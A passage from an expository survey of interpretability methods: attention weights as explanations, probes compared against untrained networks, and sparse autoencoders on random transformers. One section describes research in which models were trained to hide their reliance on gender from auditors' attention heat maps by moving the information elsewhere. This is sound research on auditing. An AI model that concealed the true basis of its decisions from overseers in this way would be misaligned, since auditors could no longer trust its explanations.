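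Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed, including the hidden states. In one example, a BiLSTM gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste" in "what a waste of time". They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the output changed by a median of 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). For this review, the search moved the attention to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Across the datasets, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts.

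The main exception was the Diabetes task, in which the model predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient has diabetes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are decisive in these summaries, so the model needs a large weight on them.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but argue that the experiments with altered weights don't support the conclusion. In a trained model, the attention component computes the weights from the hidden states, and it is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text, so no model ever produced the adversarial weights. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust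 179 weights to preserve a single output, and its success is unsurprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the assumption that an explanation must be unique. A heat map may be one of several explanations, and finding a second doesn't make the first false. This argument is more persuasive for plausible explanations than for faithful ones. They grant that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, the weights don't show how it gets from the input to the output.

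Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained the same BiLSTM models with every attention weight fixed to the same value and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are right. On AG News, F1 was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with uniform ones. On 20 Newsgroups it was 0.942 and 0.934. Attention mattered more on Diabetes, where the scores were 0.775 and 0.706. They conclude that the two news datasets are poor test cases, because shuffling the weights can't do much harm when the model hardly needs them. That is a fair criticism of the shuffling experiment, but someone reading a heat map from AG News couldn't tell from it that the model hardly needs attention.

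They next trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights, to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. It varied little on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but a lot on the Diabetes summaries of patients without the disease. This makes the adversarial weights for those summaries less remarkable.

In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word alone, and averaged the words using weights from different sources. On Diabetes, this diagnostic model reached an F1 of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with adversarial weights, and 0.404 with uniform ones. The BiLSTM's trained weights also outperformed the adversarial ones on IMDB (0.905 against 0.700) and SST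 (0.824 against 0.592), but the two performed about equally on the Anemia task, where the model distinguishes two forms of the disease.

Unlike those of Jain and Wallace, these adversarial weights came from a complete model. Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained it to match the original model's outputs while moving its attention as far away as possible, by minimizing

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

TVD measures the difference between the two models' outputs, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. On Diabetes, the adversarial model's F1 fell to 0.690 at the setting used for the diagnostic. On IMDB it stayed at 0.905, about the same as the original model's, even though the two models' attention weights were very different. So a BiLSTM could predict well with the same weights that hurt the diagnostic model's performance, probably because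 the hidden states with large weights carried information from the rest of the review, while the words at those positions meant little on their own.

The diagnostic experiment shows that trained attention tends to pick out informative words, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words for a given prediction, since a good list of sentiment words might also help the diagnostic model. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe the weights as encoding a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the model. They also confirm that adversarial models exist for some tasks, which they say should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention.

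### What depends on the model

Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for trained and random networks. Attention weights, by contrast, generally change with the model's learned parameters, which are used to compute them. The drop in F1 on Diabetes with uniform weights also shows that training can make the weights useful. But it is doubtful whether they single out a reason for the prediction. This is mainly a problem of non-unique explanations, which a randomization test can't detect.

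However, the output weights θ don't appear in the formula for αₜ, so replacing them in a trained model leaves the heat map unchanged. In the example with two words, let the attention weights be 0.95 and 0.05, and change θ from (2, 0) to (0, 20). Swapping the attention weights made no difference to the output before, but now it changes the output from 1.8 to −1.8. The heat map is the same for both values of θ, so finding out whether an attention weight matters requires looking at what the model does with the average.

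Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights by deleting hidden states from the weighted average. They set the largest weight to 0, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their main model encodes sentences and then computes attention over them, usually ten or fewer. Deleting the top sentence nearly always changed the output more than deleting a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the decision. This may be because several sentences in a document can each be enough for the decision, such as when a document about sport mentions it more than once.

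They then deleted hidden states one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks hidden states well, deleting those with the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. This often took fewer deletions than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight took fewer still. In every model with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. When Serrano and Smith removed the encoder, so that each vector stood for one word, the decision changed after far fewer deletions, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This fits the results of Jain and Wallace with their simple encoder, and suggests that much of the problem comes from treating a hidden state as if it were the word at the same position.

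### Models trained to hide what they use

The mismatch between words and hidden states also makes it possible to deceive an auditor. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. They had skewed the data so that gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM reached 96.4 percent accuracy with half of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.", and 93.3 percent when the researchers removed the clue. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

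−λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on the gender words. The new model put less than 0.1 percent of its attention on them and was just as accurate, so it must still have been using gender. The method also worked on BERT, even when the penalty applied to whichever of its attention components had the most weight on these words.

Three graduate students looked at heat maps from the BiLSTM models. They suspected an influence of gender in 66 percent of the predictions with the original attention and in none with the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, giving the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 and the originals 3.00.

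To find out how the models did it, Pruthi and colleagues used an easier task, identifying a person's gender from a biography. When they set the remaining attention on the gender words to exactly 0, the manipulated BiLSTM still got over 99 percent right, because its encoder had copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without such an encoder fell to about 50 percent. It had relied on making the vectors for these words longer. Each vector hₜ is multiplied by its weight αₜ in the average, so a vector 100 times as long needs only a hundredth of the weight to contribute as much.

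These models compute the deceptive weights themselves, so the objection that no real model produces the adversarial weights doesn't apply here. But they do so only because someone trained them to. The experiment is a reason to doubt attention as evidence in an audit of an untrusted developer, but it is weaker evidence about models trained in the ordinary way.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) gives a more favourable account of ordinary models. Wen and colleagues ranked hidden states by attention weight and estimated how much information the states at each rank carry about the output. In BiLSTM models with additive attention, which scores hidden states using a small neural network, states with larger weights tended to carry more. The order was unreliable when the weights were close together, and results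 were worse with scaled dot-product scoring, another common method. The pattern also held under adversarial attention. Wen and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two very different heat maps for the same prediction may both score well on the measure.

### Attention maps in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention in every layer, usually with several sets of weights (heads) in parallel. The layers therefore repeatedly mix information from different positions. Even so, people widely use attention weights to debug and analyse these models, according to the survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026).

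One popular remedy is attention rollout, which follows the weights through all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes how it works in a vision transformer. For each layer l, the method averages the attention matrices of the heads into Ā⁽ˡ⁾ and mixes in the identity matrix I, to account for the skip connections:

Â⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 Ā⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I

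Multiplying these matrices across the layers estimates how much each image patch contributes to the position that supplies the classifier's input. This accounts for some of the mixing, but the calculation still omits the output weights, so the map is the same for every label.

Randomization tests on vision transformers have given mixed results. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) introduces a map that accumulates attention across layers, and tests it on the image classifier DeiT-small. The maps degraded as the attention layers were randomized from the top down, so they do depend on the model, though the evidence consists only of example pictures.

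Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, got a less clear result for a version of rollout that uses gradients, in small transformers for medical images. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps remained close to 1, but the agreement between their patch rankings and the overlap between their top patches fell. The similarity may have stayed high because of how cosine similarity is calculated. If every patch has a positive value and the values vary by only 10 percent around their mean, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The ranking is more informative in that case.

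*Playing the network backward* (2026) tested methods that pass the score back through the network, including one that treats the attention pattern as fixed. After randomization, this method's maps for the transformer ViT-B/16 had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original maps, the highest of all the methods tested. However, the randomization left the layers that compute the attention pattern unchanged, so some of the similarity could come from what the model had learned.

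Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied small language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. Replacing articles, prepositions or punctuation marks in a text could hurt the models' predictions, so Dangal and Shakya tried to improve predictions by raising the attention on these words and marks. They raised it by 16 to 24 percent in the two models for which they give figures, but predictions didn't improve overall. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. However, the increase was small in absolute terms, from about 1.1 to at most 1.4 percent of the attention at a typical position, and they checked it only at short distances.

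*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The sharpness of the attention map had almost no correlation (0.001) with whether the answer was right, but hiding the top 30 percent of image patches still cut accuracy by 8 to 11 points. A sharp map therefore doesn't indicate a correct answer, though it may still be faithful to the model.

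Attention can track important regions closely when developers train it to do so. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated component for finding the relevant parts of an image. Hiding the regions with the most attention lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7 percent. This is strong evidence that the high-attention regions contain information the model relies on. But random regions are a weak comparison, and a separate object detector that marked whatever the question asked about might have done equally well.

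Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, made a similar comparison with models of gene activity. Geneformer is a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells, and biologists have used attention between genes in such models as evidence that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov tested whether attention weights predict which genes change their activity when experimenters suppress a given gene. The score is the probability that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention scored 0.704, and the correlation between the two genes' activity, which requires no model, scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies between cells scored 0.881.

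Making the attention weights uniform in the heads that best matched known regulation did not change the score, although it did change the model's internal states. In another cell type, attention clearly beat correlation (0.748 against 0.658), but variability alone again did better (0.866).

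## Probes that succeed on untrained networks

Unlike saliency maps and attention weights, which concern single predictions, probes test what information a network's activations contain in general, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a rich catalogue of such information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. But probes on untrained networks often did nearly as well, which made it unclear how much of the catalogue described anything the networks had learned.

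### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers run a network on labelled sentences and record an activation vector h for each sentence or word. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from h, keeping the network's own weights fixed, and test the classifier on new sentences. A linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

where A and b are learned weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. An MLP probe is a multilayer perceptron, which adds a hidden layer with a ReLU g:

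softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) state the usual interpretation in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*: if the classifier can predict the tense of a sentence's main verb, the network must be "storing readable tense information" in its activations. They built ten such tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. In the tense task, none of the verbs in the test set appeared as targets in training.

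A probe's accuracy depends on the labelled examples and the classifier as well as on the network. If the words of a sentence determine its label and the activations preserve those words, the classifier itself can learn the rule from the examples.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Conneau and colleagues included untrained networks in their comparison. The table shows the accuracy of MLP probes on a BiLSTM that summarizes a sentence by taking the largest value of each entry across its hidden states. They trained this network in seven ways, including on translation and next-sentence prediction.

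| Task | Average of word vectors | Untrained BiLSTM | Trained BiLSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 91.6 | 88.8 | 10.3–87.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4–90.9 |
| Singular or plural subject | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7–95.1 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6–63.8 |
| Whether someone replaced a word | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1–73.6 |

The untrained network preserved which word a sentence contained better than every trained network did, and it preserved tense about as well. Training helped more with tree depth, but the highest score came from a network trained to imitate the parser that had produced the labels. The best of the other trained networks scored 52.3.

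The word vectors explain much of this. The "untrained" BiLSTM still received vectors from fastText, which had learned them from a large amount of text, and such vectors reflect tense and number. In 95.2 percent of the test sentences, the main verb had the same tense as most of the other verbs, so averaging the vectors was enough to predict its tense. Success on the last task is harder to explain, because averaging barely beats guessing. Conneau and colleagues suspect that the architecture helps, but they couldn't say how. On a sample of these sentences, the untrained network classified 83 percent as altered, when only about half were.

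Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also randomized the word vectors. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech and supertag in newspaper text. A supertag is a much finer label for a word's grammatical role, with 1,327 possible values. On an untrained LSTM, the probes reached 93.7 percent accuracy for parts of speech and 85.4 percent for supertags, compared with 97.0 and 93.1 percent on the best trained network, a bidirectional language model. Always choosing a word's most frequent label gave 89.9 and 71.6 percent, so the untrained network provided information about the word's context as well as the word itself.

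For example, suppose a random network assigns the number 1 to "the", 2 to "to" and 5 to "run", and its activation at each word is that word's number plus a tenth of the previous word's. At "run", the activation is 5.1 in "the run" and 5.2 in "to run". A probe trained on labelled examples of both can learn that 5.1 means noun and 5.2 means verb. The network has learned no grammar, but its activations preserve the word and its neighbour in a form the probe can look up.

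Zhang and Bowman tested this account by training probes to predict neighbouring words. Untrained networks did better than all the trained ones, which had presumably discarded some of this detail in favour of more useful features. Looking up combinations of words also takes many examples. With 1 percent of the probe's training data, accuracy on parts of speech fell only to 94.8 percent for the best language model, but to 74.5 percent for the untrained network, which is below the 81.8 percent from choosing the most frequent label. This is good evidence that the trained network had learned something about grammar, though this was largely hidden when the probe was trained on the full data.

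Comparisons between layers can be misleading in the same way. Earlier work had found that the first layer of a translation network was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in untrained networks, so it may come from the architecture.

### Control tasks

A second kind of baseline keeps the trained network and randomizes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and gave it to each occurrence of that word. "Run" might always count as an adjective and "the" always as a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang define

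selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model with two BiLSTM layers, an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3 on real parts of speech and 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, for a selectivity of 26.0. The MLP was therefore only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech, but much better at memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, hardly improved selectivity.

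Selectivity also reversed the order of ELMo's layers. The table includes an untrained BiLSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

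The first layer seems to represent parts of speech better than the second when judged by accuracy, and an MLP probe is even slightly less accurate on the second layer than on an untrained network. But the second layer has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer make more use of word identity, which is easier to read from that layer.

This is plausible, but the second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it contains more grammar. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real task and 6.0 points on the control task, so the whole gain in selectivity came from worse memorization. A layer that merely retained less information about word identity could gain selectivity in the same way, as long as accuracy fell less on the real task than on the control task.

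The choice of task also matters. Part-of-speech tagging is a weak test because a word's part of speech can usually be predicted from the word alone. When a probe instead had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the untrained BiLSTM scored 79.9 and ELMo's first layer scored 89.7.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenged the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe by showing that it also depends on the network. When they randomized GPT-2's weights, the control accuracy of an MLP probe fell from 69.6 to 45.7, and that of a linear probe fell from 48.8 to 35.8. A control task therefore also measures how easily a probe can recognize words from the activations.

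Li and colleagues also compared these probes with a prompting probe, which adds no classifier. It learns vectors to place before the text and reads the label from GPT-2's next-token prediction. It scored 94.3 on real parts of speech and 74.5 on the control task, which makes it the least selective of the three. On the random network, it reached only 13.1 on the real task, barely above the 12.6 from always guessing the most common label, while the linear probe reached 38.8 and the MLP probe 47.9. The prompting probe therefore looks like the worst of the three by the control task and the best by the random network. Li and colleagues prefer the random network as a baseline, but they acknowledge that noise in a random GPT-2 may prevent the learned vectors from working. In that case, the low score reflects difficulty in training the probe as well as a lack of information in the network.

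### Information and ease of extraction

Control tasks favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives the right label, can't be lower than H(T | R), so the best probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, a probe that extracts grammar from the activations is no different from one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks penalize memorization, which is part of knowing a language,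 and that they remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in a control task.

Their definition has an awkward consequence. Suppose a network produces different activations for every sentence S. Then some function can recover the sentence from the activations exactly. Since processing can't add information,

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

so the activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. Nothing in the proof requires training. It applies equally to a random network whose activations differ between sentences, so a perfect probe with access to all the activations would get the same score on BERT, on a randomized BERT and on the plain text. Its score would be completely insensitive to the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that a perfect probe can teach us only about language.

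Real probes are far from perfect. Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 given the fastText vector and to 0.23 given BERT's activations. BERT did better in only five languages. In Turkish it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and fastText only 0.23, although in theory BERT's activations can't contain less information than the word itself. The probe had too little data to extract all of that information. The difference between networks is therefore how easily a probe can extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous measure of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) develops one that accounts for limited data.

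Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed another. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels using as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe. Alice therefore sends a small first block without one. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total is

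L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns a general rule from a few examples gives a short code. One that must memorize the label of each word makes many expensive mistakes first.

On ELMo's first layer, an MLP probe was 97.5 percent accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9 percent accurate on random ones, but the code was 96 kilobits long for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but their code was longer (302 against 173 kilobits). Of the ten versions of the probe that Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, eight gave a misleading accuracy and none gave a misleading code length.

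They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. The table gives results for the first layer.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Kilobits, word vectors only | Kilobits, random layers | Kilobits, trained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 77.6 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
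| Grammatical relation between words | 94.0 / 90.3 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 90.7 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

Code length separates the trained and random networks more clearly than accuracy does, but the random network is still needed for comparison. For parts of speech, random layers shortened the code 62 percent as much as trained layers did, relative to word vectors alone. For types of phrase, they shortened it only 12 percent as much. A researcher who reported only the trained network's code length couldn't tell how much of the reduction random layers would also produce.

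### Encoded and used

Even information that a network learned in training may not affect its output. Suppose the first entry of an activation records a review's sentiment, the second records its tense, and the output is 1 times the first entry plus 0 times the second. A probe can predict the tense perfectly, although tense never affects the output. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't reveal this, because the random network might not record tense.

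Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties they don't need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. For a BiLSTM with averaged hidden states, probes for tense reached 82.8 percent accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after mixed-tense training.

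Most of this information came from word vectors learned beforehand. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors and trained them along with a network on the full dataset, the accuracy of the tense probe fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy was still similar for the past-tense and mixed-tense networks (63.1 and 63.8 percent, where guessing gives 50), so whether the task required tense made no visible difference.

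Researchers used an artificial task to avoid the complications of real language. A network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. They did worse when the network's activations had fewer entries, perhaps because a smaller network has less room for irrelevant information.

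*Amnesic Probing* (2020) responds to this problem by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. For example, it removes information about parts of speech from BERT and checks how well BERT still predicts words. It found that high probe accuracy did not imply that BERT used the property for its predictions. The method tests a causal claim that an ordinary probe can't, but its results depend on how well it removes the property. Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties by adversarial training and did not fully succeed. They also point out that a network doesn't need a property if it performs just as well without it, but a drop in performance doesn't prove that the property mattered.

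### Null models and surface text in language models

The same problems affect transformers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports that a simple probe on its randomized BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, presumably from the words themselves.

The paper then compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomized copies, and calls a result significant only if few of the copies do as well. For sentiment, it trained linear probes on 1,000 sentences using the average activation at each layer of BERT. The probes did far better than random guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than those on the randomized copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers gave significant results. The accuracy of the sentiment probes is therefore no evidence that BERT represents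 sentiment, though it may still do so, since the sample was small and averaging discards word order.

A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, contains a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Their R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that they account for, was already about 0.45 for the word vectors that enter the first layer. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so its layers do contribute something. But the randomized copies kept the trained word vectors, so the test measures only what the later layers add and is not evidence against geographical knowledge in the word vectors themselves.

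Comparisons other than random weights are also useful. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Such a probe learns to separate suspect texts from texts the model wasn't trained on, and it can do this using any difference in topic or style. Braun cites earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model did well on popular test collections, because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods. One published probe had an AUC of 69.8 on such a collection, where 50 is guessing, but only 54.0 and 51.9 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with comparable texts as the unseen set.

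Braun's own method measures how a probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and subtracts the change expected from surface differences between the texts. It uses activations from before the answer to a question appears. Otherwise the probe might detect that the model can answer the question, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain. The correction was large. When the two sets of texts came from different periods, the accuracy expected from surface differences varied by up to 29.1 points between layers.

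The correction also introduced uncertainty. When Braun recalculated it with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used to judge significance. Accounting for this variation changed the only significant result from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745. After this adjustment, none of the tests on the Pythia models or the deliberately contaminated models showed contamination. The contaminated models had certainly seen the questions, so the method may be too weak to detect a real trace of them.

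## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels, whereas a probe can find only the properties that a researcher has thought to label. An SAE splits a network's activations into thousands of features, and a language model then describes each feature in words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to transformers with random weights, and the descriptions scored about as well as those for trained transformers.

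### Splitting activations into a dictionary

A single neuron, which supplies one entry of an activation, often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are not the simplest pieces to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

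*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) bases its use of SAEs on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its activation space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, which would explain why it responds to a mixture of concepts.

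Dictionary learning is the attempt to recover these directions from the activations. In an SAE, an encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the directions in the dictionary, and the entries of f say how active each one is. A latent is one such direction together with its activity. Training adjusts the weights of the SAE, but not those of the network, to minimize

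L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

when every direction has length 1. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to 0.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE could rebuild it from the first two directions with activities of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone with an activity of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but their total activities are 2.8 and 2, so the penalty favours the single latent. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to 0.

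The loss does not depend on what the network does with x afterwards. Researchers can therefore train an SAE on any collection of vectors, including the activations of a network that computes nothing useful.

### Scoring the descriptions

Researchers usually have a language model describe an SAE's latents and then score the descriptions. They first run the network and the SAE on a large amount of text and collect passages in which a given latent is active. A language model reads some of these passages and writes a short description, such as "the colour black". A judge, also a language model, then receives the description and new passages.

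In detection, the judge identifies which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked, and the judge decides whether the latent is active on them. If the latent is active on "black" in "The black cat slept", the right answer is yes when "black" is marked and no when "slept" is marked. Heap and colleagues summarize the answers as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

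An older method, simulation, has the language model predict how active the latent is at each token, then correlates the predictions with the actual activations.

All three methods test whether a description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that is active on every occurrence of "vegetables" and nowhere else is easy to describe and should score close to 1. One that tracks sarcasm is more interesting but harder to predict from a short description. Simpler latents therefore tend to score higher, whether or not the network had to learn anything to produce them.

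### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training (step 0). The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, Heap and colleagues compared five variants:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
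- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent tokens when they enter and leave the network)
- the model at step 0
- a control, in which the weights were trained but every token entered as fresh random noise, so that "the" had a different vector each time it appeared

They trained TopK SAEs on each variant's activations over 100 million tokens of text, with k = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries. An activation with 512 entries would get 32,768 latents, of which at most 32 are active at once. For every SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 write and judge the descriptions.

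The trained and random models had similar score curves at every size, with both fuzzing and detection, while the control stayed near chance. The paper also reports individual scores, summarized in the table, for two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of the largest model (16 latents per variant). Entropy, explained below, is close to 0 when a latent responds to a single token.

| Variant of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score, range | Fuzzing score, average | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–28 |
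|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.625–0.993 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.620–1.000 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.572–0.979 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Step 0 | 0.650–0.971 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Control (noise as input) | 0.393–0.565 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Sixteen latents are too few for precise averages, but the trained and random networks' scores clearly overlap. The only perfect score is for a random network's latent in layer 28 that responds to the ampersand. The scores separate in layers 24 and 28, where the random networks' twelve latents average 0.91 and the trained network's four average 0.71. Heap and colleagues also note that the trained model's curves get worse in its later layers, where one would expect the most abstract concepts.

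Some high scores are suspicious. One latent in a fully random network is active on the letters "cou" in words such as "couple". It scores 0.946 even though its description is "Polite expressions of gratitude, commonly used in informal written communication". The published examples may contain an error, or a judge who sees several passages together may notice that the same letters are repeatedly marked and answer correctly without relying on the description.

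The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models broadly equally well, and often did far worse on the control. The comparison has to exclude "loss recovered", a standard measure of how much the network's predictions worsen when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, because a random network's predictions are very poor either way.

The results held when Heap and colleagues changed the dictionary size, halved k, or trained some of the SAEs on a billion tokens. On Pythia-1B, they also trained deliberately poor SAEs with twice as many latents as activation entries and k = 4. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing the activations, but their descriptions scored about as well as those of the other SAEs. The score can therefore fail to reflect defects in the SAE as well as in the network, a problem that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies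 by randomizing parts of the dictionary instead of the model.

The control is a weak baseline. Its fresh noise removes any stable link between a token and its activation, so no description in terms of words could succeed. A random network preserves that link. The finding that random networks resemble trained ones more than they resemble the control is therefore little evidence of how close the resemblance is. Comparing the scores of random and trained networks directly is more informative.

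### Single tokens and broader patterns

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents differed even though the scores didn't. They took the passages that activated a latent most strongly, worked out the share pₜ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token t, and computed the entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

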